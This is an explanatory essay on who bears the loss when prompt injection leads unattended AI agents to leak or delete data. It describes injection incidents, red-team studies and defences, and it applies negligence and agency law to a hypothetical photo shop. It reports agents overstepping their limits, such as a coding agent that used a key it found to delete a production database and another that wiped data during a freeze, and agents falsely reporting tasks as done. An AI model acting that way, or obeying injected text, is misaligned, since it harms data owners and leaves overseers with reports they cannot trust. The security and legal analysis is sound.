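# Who pays when injected content makes an unattended AI agent leak or delete data

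## What happens when injected content steers an unattended agent?

An AI agent is software that connects a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to tools that can send mail, open web pages or delete files. Many businesses now run agents unattended, without a person approving each step. Outsiders write much of what these agents read, and they can hide instructions in it. An agent that follows those instructions as if they came from its own user may send private records to a stranger or erase files. Security specialists call the attack prompt injection and the hidden instructions injected content.

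The person who planted the instructions is the obvious one to pay, but victims can seldom identify that person, let alone collect. The loss then falls on the people whose data was leaked or deleted, the business that ran the agent, or the companies that built it. How the law divides the loss among them depends a good deal on what went wrong technically and who could have prevented it.

### From reading to acting

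A language model takes in one long sequence of text and produces more text. At each step, the software around the model assembles that sequence from the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the work so far and whatever the agent has just fetched, such as the body of an email. If the model's output includes a command to use a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the sequence and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends.

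Most software keeps commands and data apart, so a mail program displays a message without carrying out the instructions in it. A language model receives both as text in the same sequence, with no firm barrier between them. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, treats it as well known that language models "cannot distinguish between data and instructions". Developers can mark which passages come from outside and train models to give them less weight, which makes injection rarer but does not rule it out. A person who checked an email containing injected text might notice nothing, because the text can be invisible to a human reader and still reach the AI, as Lee and Wood explain to fellow lawyers in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (2026).

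A misled model produces only bad text unless the agent's permissions let it do harm. To leak data, an agent needs access to private data and a way to send it out. An agent that reads a company's files and answers its mail has both. To delete data, an agent needs permission to change or remove files. An agent that can read one folder and send nothing is just as easy to mislead, but an attacker can do little with it.

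In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, storage and largely unrestricted control of a virtual machine, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that by default prompts an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention, for instance by replying to an email. Between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., that makes 24 rounds with nobody at the desk. An OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach every file, credential and service on that computer. An owner who puts it on a separate machine can grant access piece by piece, such as permission to read a calendar without changing it.

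The study documents eleven cases, including disclosure of sensitive information, destructive commands and compliance with people who had no authority over the agent. In several, the agent reported a task as complete when it was not, so an owner who relies on the morning's report may learn of a loss late. The study is limited as evidence about unattended running because OpenClaw's scheduling functions often failed during the experiment, and most actions that looked autonomous still involved a person who, for example, noticed a fault or restarted a job. Some attacks also did not work, including an injection broadcast to the agents. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, which a single success is enough to show, and their results do not measure how often agents fail.

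Criminals have also started using this method. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their human users. On 5 December, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (2026) described three similar ways to steal data through Microsoft's AI assistant without the victim having to open or press anything. The lawyers Bush and Gray therefore place the exposure "on the reading side", with whoever lets an AI tool process incoming documents.

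### What recorded injections have cost

The best-documented losses are in cryptocurrency, where anyone can see transfers. Bankr is a trading service whose agent, Bankrbot, carries out transactions on request. In May 2026 an attacker used a public message on the social network X to get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make Bankrbot transfer 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok's account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at $150,000, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts them at $150,000 to $200,000.

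Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the money had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the token's holders. On the lower estimate, that left some $30,000 in dispute. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the taker reportedly kept some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The founder also said that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. That makes it hard to say who was running the agent in a legal sense, since xAI had no administrator for the wallet and Bankr disclaimed control of it.

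A second breach followed within weeks. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets and promised to reimburse "any and all lost funds". MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, believes prompt injection was part of the method. Yu Xian traced $440,000 to three addresses linked to the attacker. Bankr, which sold the service, chose to take the loss to keep its customers, so this case is not evidence that a court would have made it pay.

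Theft of data and credentials is harder to trace. The makers of Cline, a programming tool, used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, describes how that agent treated the title of one report as an instruction, which let an outsider obtain the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. For the next eight hours, everyone who installed or updated the tool also received OpenClaw, without their consent and with full access to their system. The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times before it was removed. The developers who received it had no say in how the sorting agent ran or what it could reach, but they had to clean up their own machines.

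The incident count may also include cases in which nobody lost anything. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) lists leaks through Microsoft and Salesforce agent products, which both companies issued patches for, and classifies them as harm that occurred. The entry is an AI-generated summary, and other coverage describes the same leaks as findings by security researchers. Such a demonstration matters in a later lawsuit mainly because it proves that the company knew about the vulnerability.

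### A deletion with no attacker

Agents also destroy data without any injected content. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment. It ran into a login problem. According to *AI and the Law*, a commentary by the New York law firm Wilk Auslander, the agent then found an access key in a configuration file and used it to reach the firm's cloud provider and delete the data.

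Nobody reported injected content in the PocketOS case, in which an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups. The outage lasted 30 hours and also disrupted PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data. It then restored the data, apparently in full, and changed its deletion policy, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported. In a similar earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives during a period when its user had forbidden changes. According to the blog Secure Agentics, Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company added a planning-only mode and separated test and live systems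 more strictly.

To the victim, a deletion like the one at PocketOS looks much the same as one caused by injected content, but the two differ in a lawsuit. No attacker was involved at PocketOS, so a dispute would depend on the agent's design, what the key allowed it to do, and the provider's deletion rules. When injected content causes the deletion, every defendant can point to an attacker who intended the harm and argue that only the attacker should be liable. Yet the permissions that made the damage possible could be identical in both cases, and someone on the defendants' side chose them.

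### The photo shop

Few real incidents come with a full account of the costs, so a fictional one is easier to reason about. A photo-printing shop with 2,000 customers pays €6,000 a year for an agent that handles its email and files overnight. One night an email arrives with a hidden instruction. The agent sends the shop's customer records to an outsider, then deletes two folders, one with the shop's accounts and the other with customers' private pictures. The owner finds out the next day.

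| Loss | Who suffers it first | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and notices to customers | Shop | €80,000 |
| Rebuilding the accounts | Shop | €30,000 |
| Lost trade | Shop | €120,000 |
| Fraud using the leaked records | Customers | €40,000 |
| Restoring the deleted pictures | Customers | €30,000 |
| **Total** | | **€300,000** |

The attacker wrote the email and has vanished. The shop is the deployer, the business that runs the agent on its own mail and files. An agent vendor built the agent and sold it to the shop, and a separate company, the model developer, trained the language model inside it. The 2,000 customers are affected third parties who deal with the shop and have no contract with the vendor or the developer.

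The vendor's terms cap its liability to the shop at one year's fees, €6,000. That is 2% of the total losses and under 3% of the shop's own €230,000. The customers' €70,000 averages €35 each, although fraud will not affect them all equally, and few people will sue on their own over that amount.

More than one of these parties can end up in the same lawsuit. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a question-and-answer piece on agents that broke into other companies' systems, names the agent's creator as the most obvious defendant in the United States. It says plaintiffs may also be able to sue the company that deployed the agent and the company whose defences failed. The defendants can then claim against one another, much as a shop sued over a faulty product can claim against the manufacturer. If the photo shop lost, the €6,000 cap would therefore limit how much of the judgment it could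 pass on under its contract.

### Negligence, strict liability and contract

No legal system has a settled rule for losses of this kind. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers with government backing, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) summarises its conclusion that English law can already deal with such harm through contract, negligence and product liability, and needs no special regime for AI. The statement does not bind courts. American lawyers use the same three areas of law.

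To win a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. The photo shop's customers would argue that a careful business does not let an agent that reads strangers' mail delete customers' pictures with nobody checking. A claimant suing the vendor would argue that it sold an agent without reasonable safeguards or ignored a risk it knew about. The shop and the vendor would both answer that they took sensible precautions and that the harm came from a crime they could not have foreseen. It becomes harder to argue that the crime was unforeseeable as incidents accumulate, and after Barracuda's findings about phishing emails, a vendor will have trouble calling injected email a surprise. It is harder to settle how much care the law can require when every known defence lets some attacks through.

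Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product owes compensation for the harm the defect causes, however careful the maker was. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, and it is unclear whether an agent is defective because hidden text can steer it if hidden text can steer its competitors too. There is also an older doubt about whether software counts as a product. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that this body of law developed around tangible goods and that software-based agents complicate it. In the European Union, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

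A contract can settle in advance who will bear a loss. Software sellers typically include a disclaimer, which rejects promises or responsibility they would otherwise bear, and a liability cap like the photo shop's. Providers of AI tools do the same. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase offers a toolkit for agents that can hold and spend money, and its terms say that what such an agent does through the software is not an act of Coinbase. Secure Agentics reads Anthropic's commercial terms as requiring the customer to judge whether the model's output suits the purpose and to cover claims that arise from using it. But a contract mostly governs only the people who made it. The photo shop's customers never accepted the €6,000 cap, and any claim they have against the vendor would come from negligence or product liability. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* makes the same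 point about English law, where contracts will often have allocated the risk and the difficult cases arise between people who have no contract.

### No ruling yet on an injection loss

As of early December 2026, no known court decision or lawsuit addresses who bears a loss caused by injected content. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), an American law firm's briefing from April, noted that US courts had yet to rule definitively even on the broader question of an AI agent's conduct. The closest anyone has come to framing the dispute concerns payments. The US rule Regulation E protects consumers against electronic payments they did not authorise. In an August interview for Jaupi's *AI Agents Can Move Money* (2026), the lawyer Chanté Eliaszadeh set out two ways to apply it to an agent that someone has tricked. One treats the injection like the theft of a password,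 so the consumer never authorised the payment. The other holds that a consumer who deliberately gave an agent access to the account made the payment possible and must bear the loss. Eliaszadeh said that no regulator or court had chosen between them. A version of the same question arises for the photo shop, since it also gave an agent access.

Judges have dealt with prompt injection only as misconduct in court. In August 2026 a Connecticut court sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself against New York Bariatric Group, for hiding commands to AI tools in the text of a motion. CyberPeace's *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* says the decision may be the first of its kind in the United States. The court did not use AI, so the commands had no effect and there was no loss to allocate. JetStream's *Court Filing with Prompt Injection Hidden Inside* counts two such rulings on two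 continents and concludes from them that the attempt alone was enough to count as misconduct. That helps against an attacker who has signed the document, but not against an anonymous one.

In a related case the same month, a US appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claim that the AI company Perplexity had broken a federal computer-crime statute by sending agents into customers' accounts, but those agents were doing what their users wanted. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a dozen suits alleging that OpenAI's chatbot contributed to deaths, mental distress or public nuisance, along with claims by patients whose health insurers allegedly used AI to refuse them care. These cases may settle whether AI companies owe users a duty of care, which would matter to the photo shop, but none of the cases Axios describes involves an outsider's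 hidden text.

Courts may not have ruled on this yet partly because of how the early incidents ended. Most of the Grok money came back, Bankr promised to reimburse its users, and PocketOS recovered its data. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue after one of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company's systems, though that incident did not involve injection. A photo shop with €230,000 in losses and an offer of €6,000 would have more reason to sue. Its lawyers would have to argue from cases about insecure software and stolen data. Wilk Auslander also draws that comparison, noting that the data breaches of the 2000s and 2010s led to disputes among retailers, card processors, cloud vendors and insurers under legal theories that predated such breaches.

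## How much care is reasonable when no defence stops every injection?

In a negligence claim over the photo shop's loss, the hard part would be deciding what care was reasonable when nobody knows how to stop the attack completely. American lawyers would probably start from two opinions about barges by Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss from its sinking because the barge had been left unattended. The barge, the *Anna C*, was moored at a pier in New York harbour in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before the accident. A tug's crew came to move another barge and handled the mooring lines badly, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's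 hull. Tugs that came to help had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

Hand weighed the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the harm if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

or, in words, if the precaution would have cost less than the loss to be expected without it. In a crowded wartime harbour, with tugs shifting barges all day, Hand thought a breakaway likely enough that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore recovered only part of the cost of the sinking. The holding went no further. Hand left open whether the attendant also had to be there at night, when the custom of the harbour might decide the matter, and accepted that attendants must be able to go ashore at times.

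Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so lawyers compare the cost of each one with the expected loss it would prevent. Juries rarely do this calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula lists the factors in their answer. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand wrote that of the three quantities only the burden of care can ever be estimated in figures, and often not even that.

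### The formula at the photo shop

Suppose the shop could have required a person to approve each deletion and outgoing message, and that this would have cost €5,000 a year in staff time and prevented 80% of attacks. The person would only need to notice that the agent was about to send 2,000 customer records to an unknown address, without having to spot the hidden text. The other 20% of attacks would get through because people in a hurry approve things without reading them.

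If the yearly chance of the €300,000 loss is 5%, the expected loss is €15,000 a year. Approval saves €12,000 of that and costs €5,000, so omitting it is careless. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is €3,000 and approval saves €2,400, so omitting it is not careless. The saving equals the cost when the yearly chance is about 2.1%, or one successful attack in 48 years.

No shop could tell from its own experience which side of that line it was on. Even with a 5% chance of attack each year, a shop would have a 60% chance of going ten years without one. This uncertainty tends to help the defendant, because the claimant has to prove carelessness. A claimant's lawyer can overcome some of this difficulty by choosing a cheaper precaution, which a smaller chance of attack would justify.

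| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss avoided if an attack would otherwise succeed | Yearly chance above which omitting it is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping deleted files recoverable for 30 days | €300 | €60,000 | 0.5% |
| Approval before sending or deleting | €5,000 | €240,000 | 2.1% |
| Not using the agent at all | €20,000 | €300,000 | 6.7% |

The €300 for storage and the €20,000 the agent saves the shop each year are assumptions. The €60,000 is the cost of rebuilding the accounts and restoring the customers' pictures. On these numbers it is hard to defend an agent that can delete files beyond recovery, even if attacks are very rare. But recoverable files don't help a customer whose leaked record has led to fraud, and that customer would have to argue for approval or some other limit on what the agent can send. Once deleted files are recoverable, approval prevents less loss, so the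 chance of an attack needed to justify it rises to 2.6%.

Another difficulty is whose losses to count in L. If a customer sues and the court counts only harm to customers, L falls from €300,000 to €70,000. At a 5% chance, approval then saves only €2,800 a year, so the shop was entitled to do without it. Economists tend to count the shop's own losses too, because one precaution protects both the shop and its customers, while a lawyer who sees negligence as a duty to other people may leave them out. *Carroll Towing* is not much help here, because the careless party in that case was the one that lost the barge.

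### How often do attacks succeed?

The chance of a loss in any year depends on how many competent hostile emails reach the agent and what share of them succeed. Published tests measure only the share that succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figure for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed instructions hidden in outside material in 3.77% of attempts. TechRepublic notes that this rate describes OpenAI's test environments and is not the probability of a real breach. If one such email a year reached the photo shop, and each success cost the full €300,000, the yearly chance of the loss would be 3.77%, and omitting approval would be careless. If one arrived every two years, the chance would be about 1.9%, and omitting approval would not be careless. Barracuda has shown that criminals send these emails, but nobody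 has published a count for small shops.

The success rates vary greatly with the test. AI companies report them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan of 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

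Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that learns from its failures, trained it on 40 programming tasks and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming material for signs of injection before the model acts on it, the rate fell to 12.80%. A claimant has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the loss, and a reduction of more than three quarters would be strong evidence of that. Over 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same tasks, and real attackers do not usually know the target system or get unlimited tries without being noticed.

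All the successful attacks in that test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard, meant to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking, had redirected about 64% of requests to the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But the customer gets the whole system, so the rate that would matter in court is the one for both models combined.

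The setting matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards. Browser results are more encouraging. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Fable 5.1 later did as well in 110 scenarios with all its safeguards on, but the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%, on a version with nine more scenarios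 and 670 more attacks. A vendor that relied on the earlier figure would have seen it more than double within months.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed collection of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and research on adaptive attacks supports this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested two popular prompt-based defences. Spotlighting marks outside text to separate it from trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences for a small open model. The average of the highest success rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive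 ones, and some defences that had done very well against fixed attacks failed up to half the time.

Larger models do better, but how much better depends on the attacker. In a Google DeepMind study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 cooperating AI agents searched for injections that would work in 100 invented tasks. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attack in 87% of the tasks through 150 attempts and in 66% through the full 320. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 1% to 5% of tasks through 150 attempts. These figures do not translate directly into the risk of a leak, because the researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and the attackers were trying to trigger harmless actions, which a model may be more likely to perform than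 sending out a customer list.

Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in more than 96% of the tasks when the attackers were weaker models. P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, can therefore rise because attackers get better tools, even if nothing changes at the photo shop. A precaution that was not worth its cost in spring may be worth it by autumn. A criminal would not get 150 tries at one small shop, but could buy the same agent, practise on it privately, and send the shop only the email that worked.

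### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that effective defences should not rely on hardening the model alone. Ordinary program code can also limit what the agent does, whatever the model produces. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks by an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence in which the model had to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before delivering it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test suited a filter well because the attacker was after particular secrets that the testers had planted. A filter at the photo shop would have to recognise customer records in whatever form the agent wrote them, and checking outgoing text does not prevent a deletion.

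A more general approach is to cut the agent's permissions whenever it reads something from outside. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While the photo shop's agent was handling a stranger's email, it could do only what a stranger could do, such as ask about prices or place an order. It could not open the customer list or delete a folder, so the attack would fail even if nobody detected it. The rule would also restrict honest customers. Someone who writes in to have old pictures removed would have to sign in or wait for a member of staff. According to The Record, the person behind a solution that David C mentioned acknowledged that it would "massively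 limit the capabilities of AI agents".

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, gives up less. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, with no access to tools, reads the outside text and extracts values such as a date or an address. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a set of rules before using any tool. The agent therefore cannot send the customer list to an address from a stranger's email unless a rule allows it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

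In Hand's terms, lost usefulness is part of the burden. An agent using CaMeL completed about a twelfth fewer tasks than an undefended one. If the photo shop lost a twelfth of the €20,000 that its agent saves, the cost would be about €1,700 a year. That is worth paying once the chance of a successful attack passes about 0.6%, assuming that the design stops nearly all attacks. This estimate probably overstates CaMeL's value, because somebody has to write the rules and hidden text can still distort what the agent reports, for example by falsifying a summary. The design also works best when the user can say in advance what needs doing, whereas an overnight agent has to deal with whatever comes in.

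### Industry custom and official guidance

A defendant will also point to common practice. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when an easterly gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings that could have sent them to shelter. Their owner had supplied none, and the few sets on board belonged to crew members and were out of order. Only one company on the coast had equipped its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand nevertheless held the owner responsible, since an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole trade may have been slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Courts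 still rely on the passage, and Go Syfert's citation page, *The Tj Hooper*, lists decisions from 1999 and 2000 that quote it.

Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can override it. The custom for agents is still forming, and some of it is moving away from human approval. Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in its programming tool Claude Code, where a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions and probes check the incoming material. A vendor that used similar automatic checks could argue that it had followed a leading company's practice. A vendor that let its agent act with no checks would have more trouble finding a custom to rely on. If it did find one, the claimant would cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the custom itself was careless.

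American courts also generally admit published guidance as evidence of what a careful business would do, but do not treat it as binding. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common software flaws developers use as checklists, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications that use language models. The US standards agency NIST described attacks through outside content in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI. These documents make it difficult for a vendor to claim it did not know about the risk, but a court cannot determine from a ranking which precaution the vendor should have taken.

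The NCSC post is more useful on that point. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this with queries that keep commands separate from data, but language models make no such separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", that it will remain a residual risk, and that a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. David C therefore advises limiting the agent's actions with safeguards outside the model, logging what it does, and watching for failed actions, which may mean that an attacker is still refining an attempt. The post also advises being wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

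David C mentions Microsoft's finding that marking outside text makes injection harder. But in tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, adaptive attacks beat this technique, called Spotlighting, more than 95% of the time. A vendor that took only this step could say that it had followed official advice, but the same post treats limits on the agent's actions as more important.

The post is a technical director's blog and would not bind an American court. In Britain it would probably carry more weight, particularly alongside the views of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator. Secure Agentics reports that the ICO, in its January 2026 paper on agents, expects organisations to "demonstrate dynamic oversight". The ICO also acknowledged that leaving governance to end users will not always be workable, and suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in robust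 controls before deployment.

### If nobody could have stopped the attack

The vendor's best argument is that every known defence sometimes fails, so a successful attack is not evidence of carelessness. This answers the claim that the vendor should have trained or bought a model that cannot be fooled, since no such model exists. The argument is weaker if the vendor chose a model that resisted 1% of attacks when another resisted 87%, although the better model may cost more, and the extra cost would count as part of the burden of taking care.

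But someone who can't prevent an attack may still be able to limit the loss, and both of Hand's cases were about limiting a loss. The tug owner could not stop the gale, and the owner of the *Anna C* could not make another company's crew handle the mooring lines properly. Each was at fault for omitting a cheap precaution that would have reduced the damage. The photo shop's lawyers would argue that the vendor was similarly at fault for letting its agent delete folders beyond recovery, and the shop's customers would make the same argument against the shop. Whether the vendor owed those customers a duty of care and whether a safer design would prove its product defective are separate questions.

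The opposite argument is that anyone who knows injection cannot be prevented is careless to run an agent unattended with wide permissions. Official guidance supports the premise that injection cannot be prevented, and the defendant's knowledge makes the loss foreseeable. Still, people often take known risks without being negligent, and on the photo shop's figures a 1% chance would not even require approval, let alone giving up the agent. The argument is much stronger when it concerns a particular permission. An agent that answers customers' emails has to send mail but does not need to export the whole customer list, and it is hard to see what the shop would lose by blocking the export.

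Running the agent unattended at night is less clearly a fault. Hand required an attendant on the barge only in daylight and did not decide whether one was needed at night, and the photo shop's attack came overnight. A small business can hardly be expected to pay someone to watch its email all night, but it could hold deletions and bulk data transfers until morning, which would delay them by a few hours.

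## Does the business that runs the agent answer for what it does?

The photo shop's customers would probably sue the shop first, since it is the business they dealt with. They could argue that what the agent did counts as the shop's own act, as the law treats an employee's careless mistake at work. They could also argue that the shop itself was careless in choosing the agent, setting its permissions or leaving it unwatched.

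The choice of rule can change what the shop owes. If the yearly chance of the loss is 1%, the shop was careless not to keep deleted files recoverable, but it could reasonably let the agent send mail without approval. Customers who had to prove the shop's own carelessness could therefore recover the €30,000 for their pictures. To recover the €40,000 lost to fraud, they would have to show that the shop had neglected some cheaper limit on outgoing data. If the law treated the agent like an employee who had carelessly mailed out the customer list, the shop would owe both sums, however sensible its precautions were.

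### Employers and employees

American lawyers look for these rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. In the Restatement, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and an employee is an agent whose principal controls how the work is done.

Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for a tort (a wrong, such as careless driving, for which the law awards compensation) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. Employees are within that scope when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. They are outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The employer is liable even if it was careful itself, so a delivery firm pays for its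 driver's careless crash even if it hired and trained the driver well.

The rule that an employer pays for an employee's tort does not fit software easily. An AI agent cannot commit a tort, because the law imposes duties only on persons. Under section 1.01, an agent must also consent to act for the principal. A comment to section 1.04 describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and gives their malfunctions the same legal consequences as those of any other tool. On that view, the customers would have to show that the shop was careless with its tool or that the tool was defective. But the comment is twenty years old, and a court might not think it fits a program that reads a letter and works out how to respond.

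Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the business that deployed the agent authorised what the agent did. The firm suggests that settings and permission toggles could count as express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a type of task may have authorised it by implication. The photo shop had authorised its agent to send mail and delete folders, but not to send that message or delete those folders. Apparent authority, which arises when an outsider reasonably believes that the principal has approved the act, doesn't help the customers, since none of them relied on the leak. The shop also didn't adopt the act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits, because there were none. These doctrines are better suited to an agent that agrees to a bad purchase than to one that leaks a customer list.

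Courts can also apply agency law to the company behind the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using it. A vendor that does part of a deployer's work may therefore be liable along with the deployer. However, *Mobley* depended on anti-discrimination law, and nobody had tampered with the software.

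### The clerk who is fooled and the clerk who steals

Suppose a night clerk, rather than an agent, received an email that seemed to come from the shop's owner and sent the customer list it asked for. The clerk was doing assigned work and meant to help the shop, so the act falls within the scope of employment even though it helped only a criminal. The customers would still have to show that the clerk was careless. If the forgery would have fooled any sensible person, the clerk committed no tort for which the shop could be liable.

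A clerk who copied the list and sold it would be acting for their own purposes, so under section 7.07 the shop would normally not be liable as the clerk's employer. The customers could still claim that the shop was careless in hiring or supervising the clerk.

An agent that follows injected content is like the fooled clerk in most respects. It has no private interest, and it was reading the shop's mail because the shop had given it that job. In *Curry v. Schletter* (2018), an employee of a North Carolina company answered a fraudulent email by sending out the staff's tax forms. A federal judge let the staff's negligence claim go ahead and treated the episode as the company's own disclosure of the data, not as a hacker's break-in. The ruling came early in the case, based on what the staff had alleged, and it involved a fooled person rather than an AI agent, but it is probably the closest decided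 case to the photo shop's leak.

The shop's lawyers would reply that the attacker took control of the agent rather than persuading it. A business answers for its employees partly because it controls their work, and that night an outsider was in control. They might compare the agent to a stolen van, since an owner generally doesn't have to pay for harm a thief causes while driving. But in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a truck's owner could be liable for an accident a thief had caused, because the owner's employee had left the truck unlocked with the key in the ignition. The shop also never lost its power to control the agent, since it could have changed the agent's permissions or switched it off at any time.

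Some courts have gone beyond the Restatement's purpose test, and their approach would help the customers. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning from shore leave to his ship in a floating dry dock turned the wheels that controlled the dock's valves. The dock flooded and partly sank. The sailor wasn't serving any Coast Guard purpose, but Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because damage by returning sailors was a risk characteristic of its activity. A lawyer could make the same argument about a business that, to save money, uses a language model instead of a clerk to read strangers' mail, because following hidden instructions is a characteristic failing of such models.

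Even a court that accepted all this would have to decide what counts as carelessness in software. If the test is what a careful human clerk would have done, the deployer would be liable for nearly every successful injection, because no clerk would mail out 2,000 records in response to text that humans can't see. If the court compared the agent with other agents instead, the result would depend on test scores like Gray Swan's, and an agent as robust as its best competitors might not count as careless. The second test favors deployers but is much harder for customers to use, since they would need experts to make the comparison. I suspect that most judges would prefer to avoid the choice and ask what the shop itself did wrong.

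### A chatbot's wrong answer

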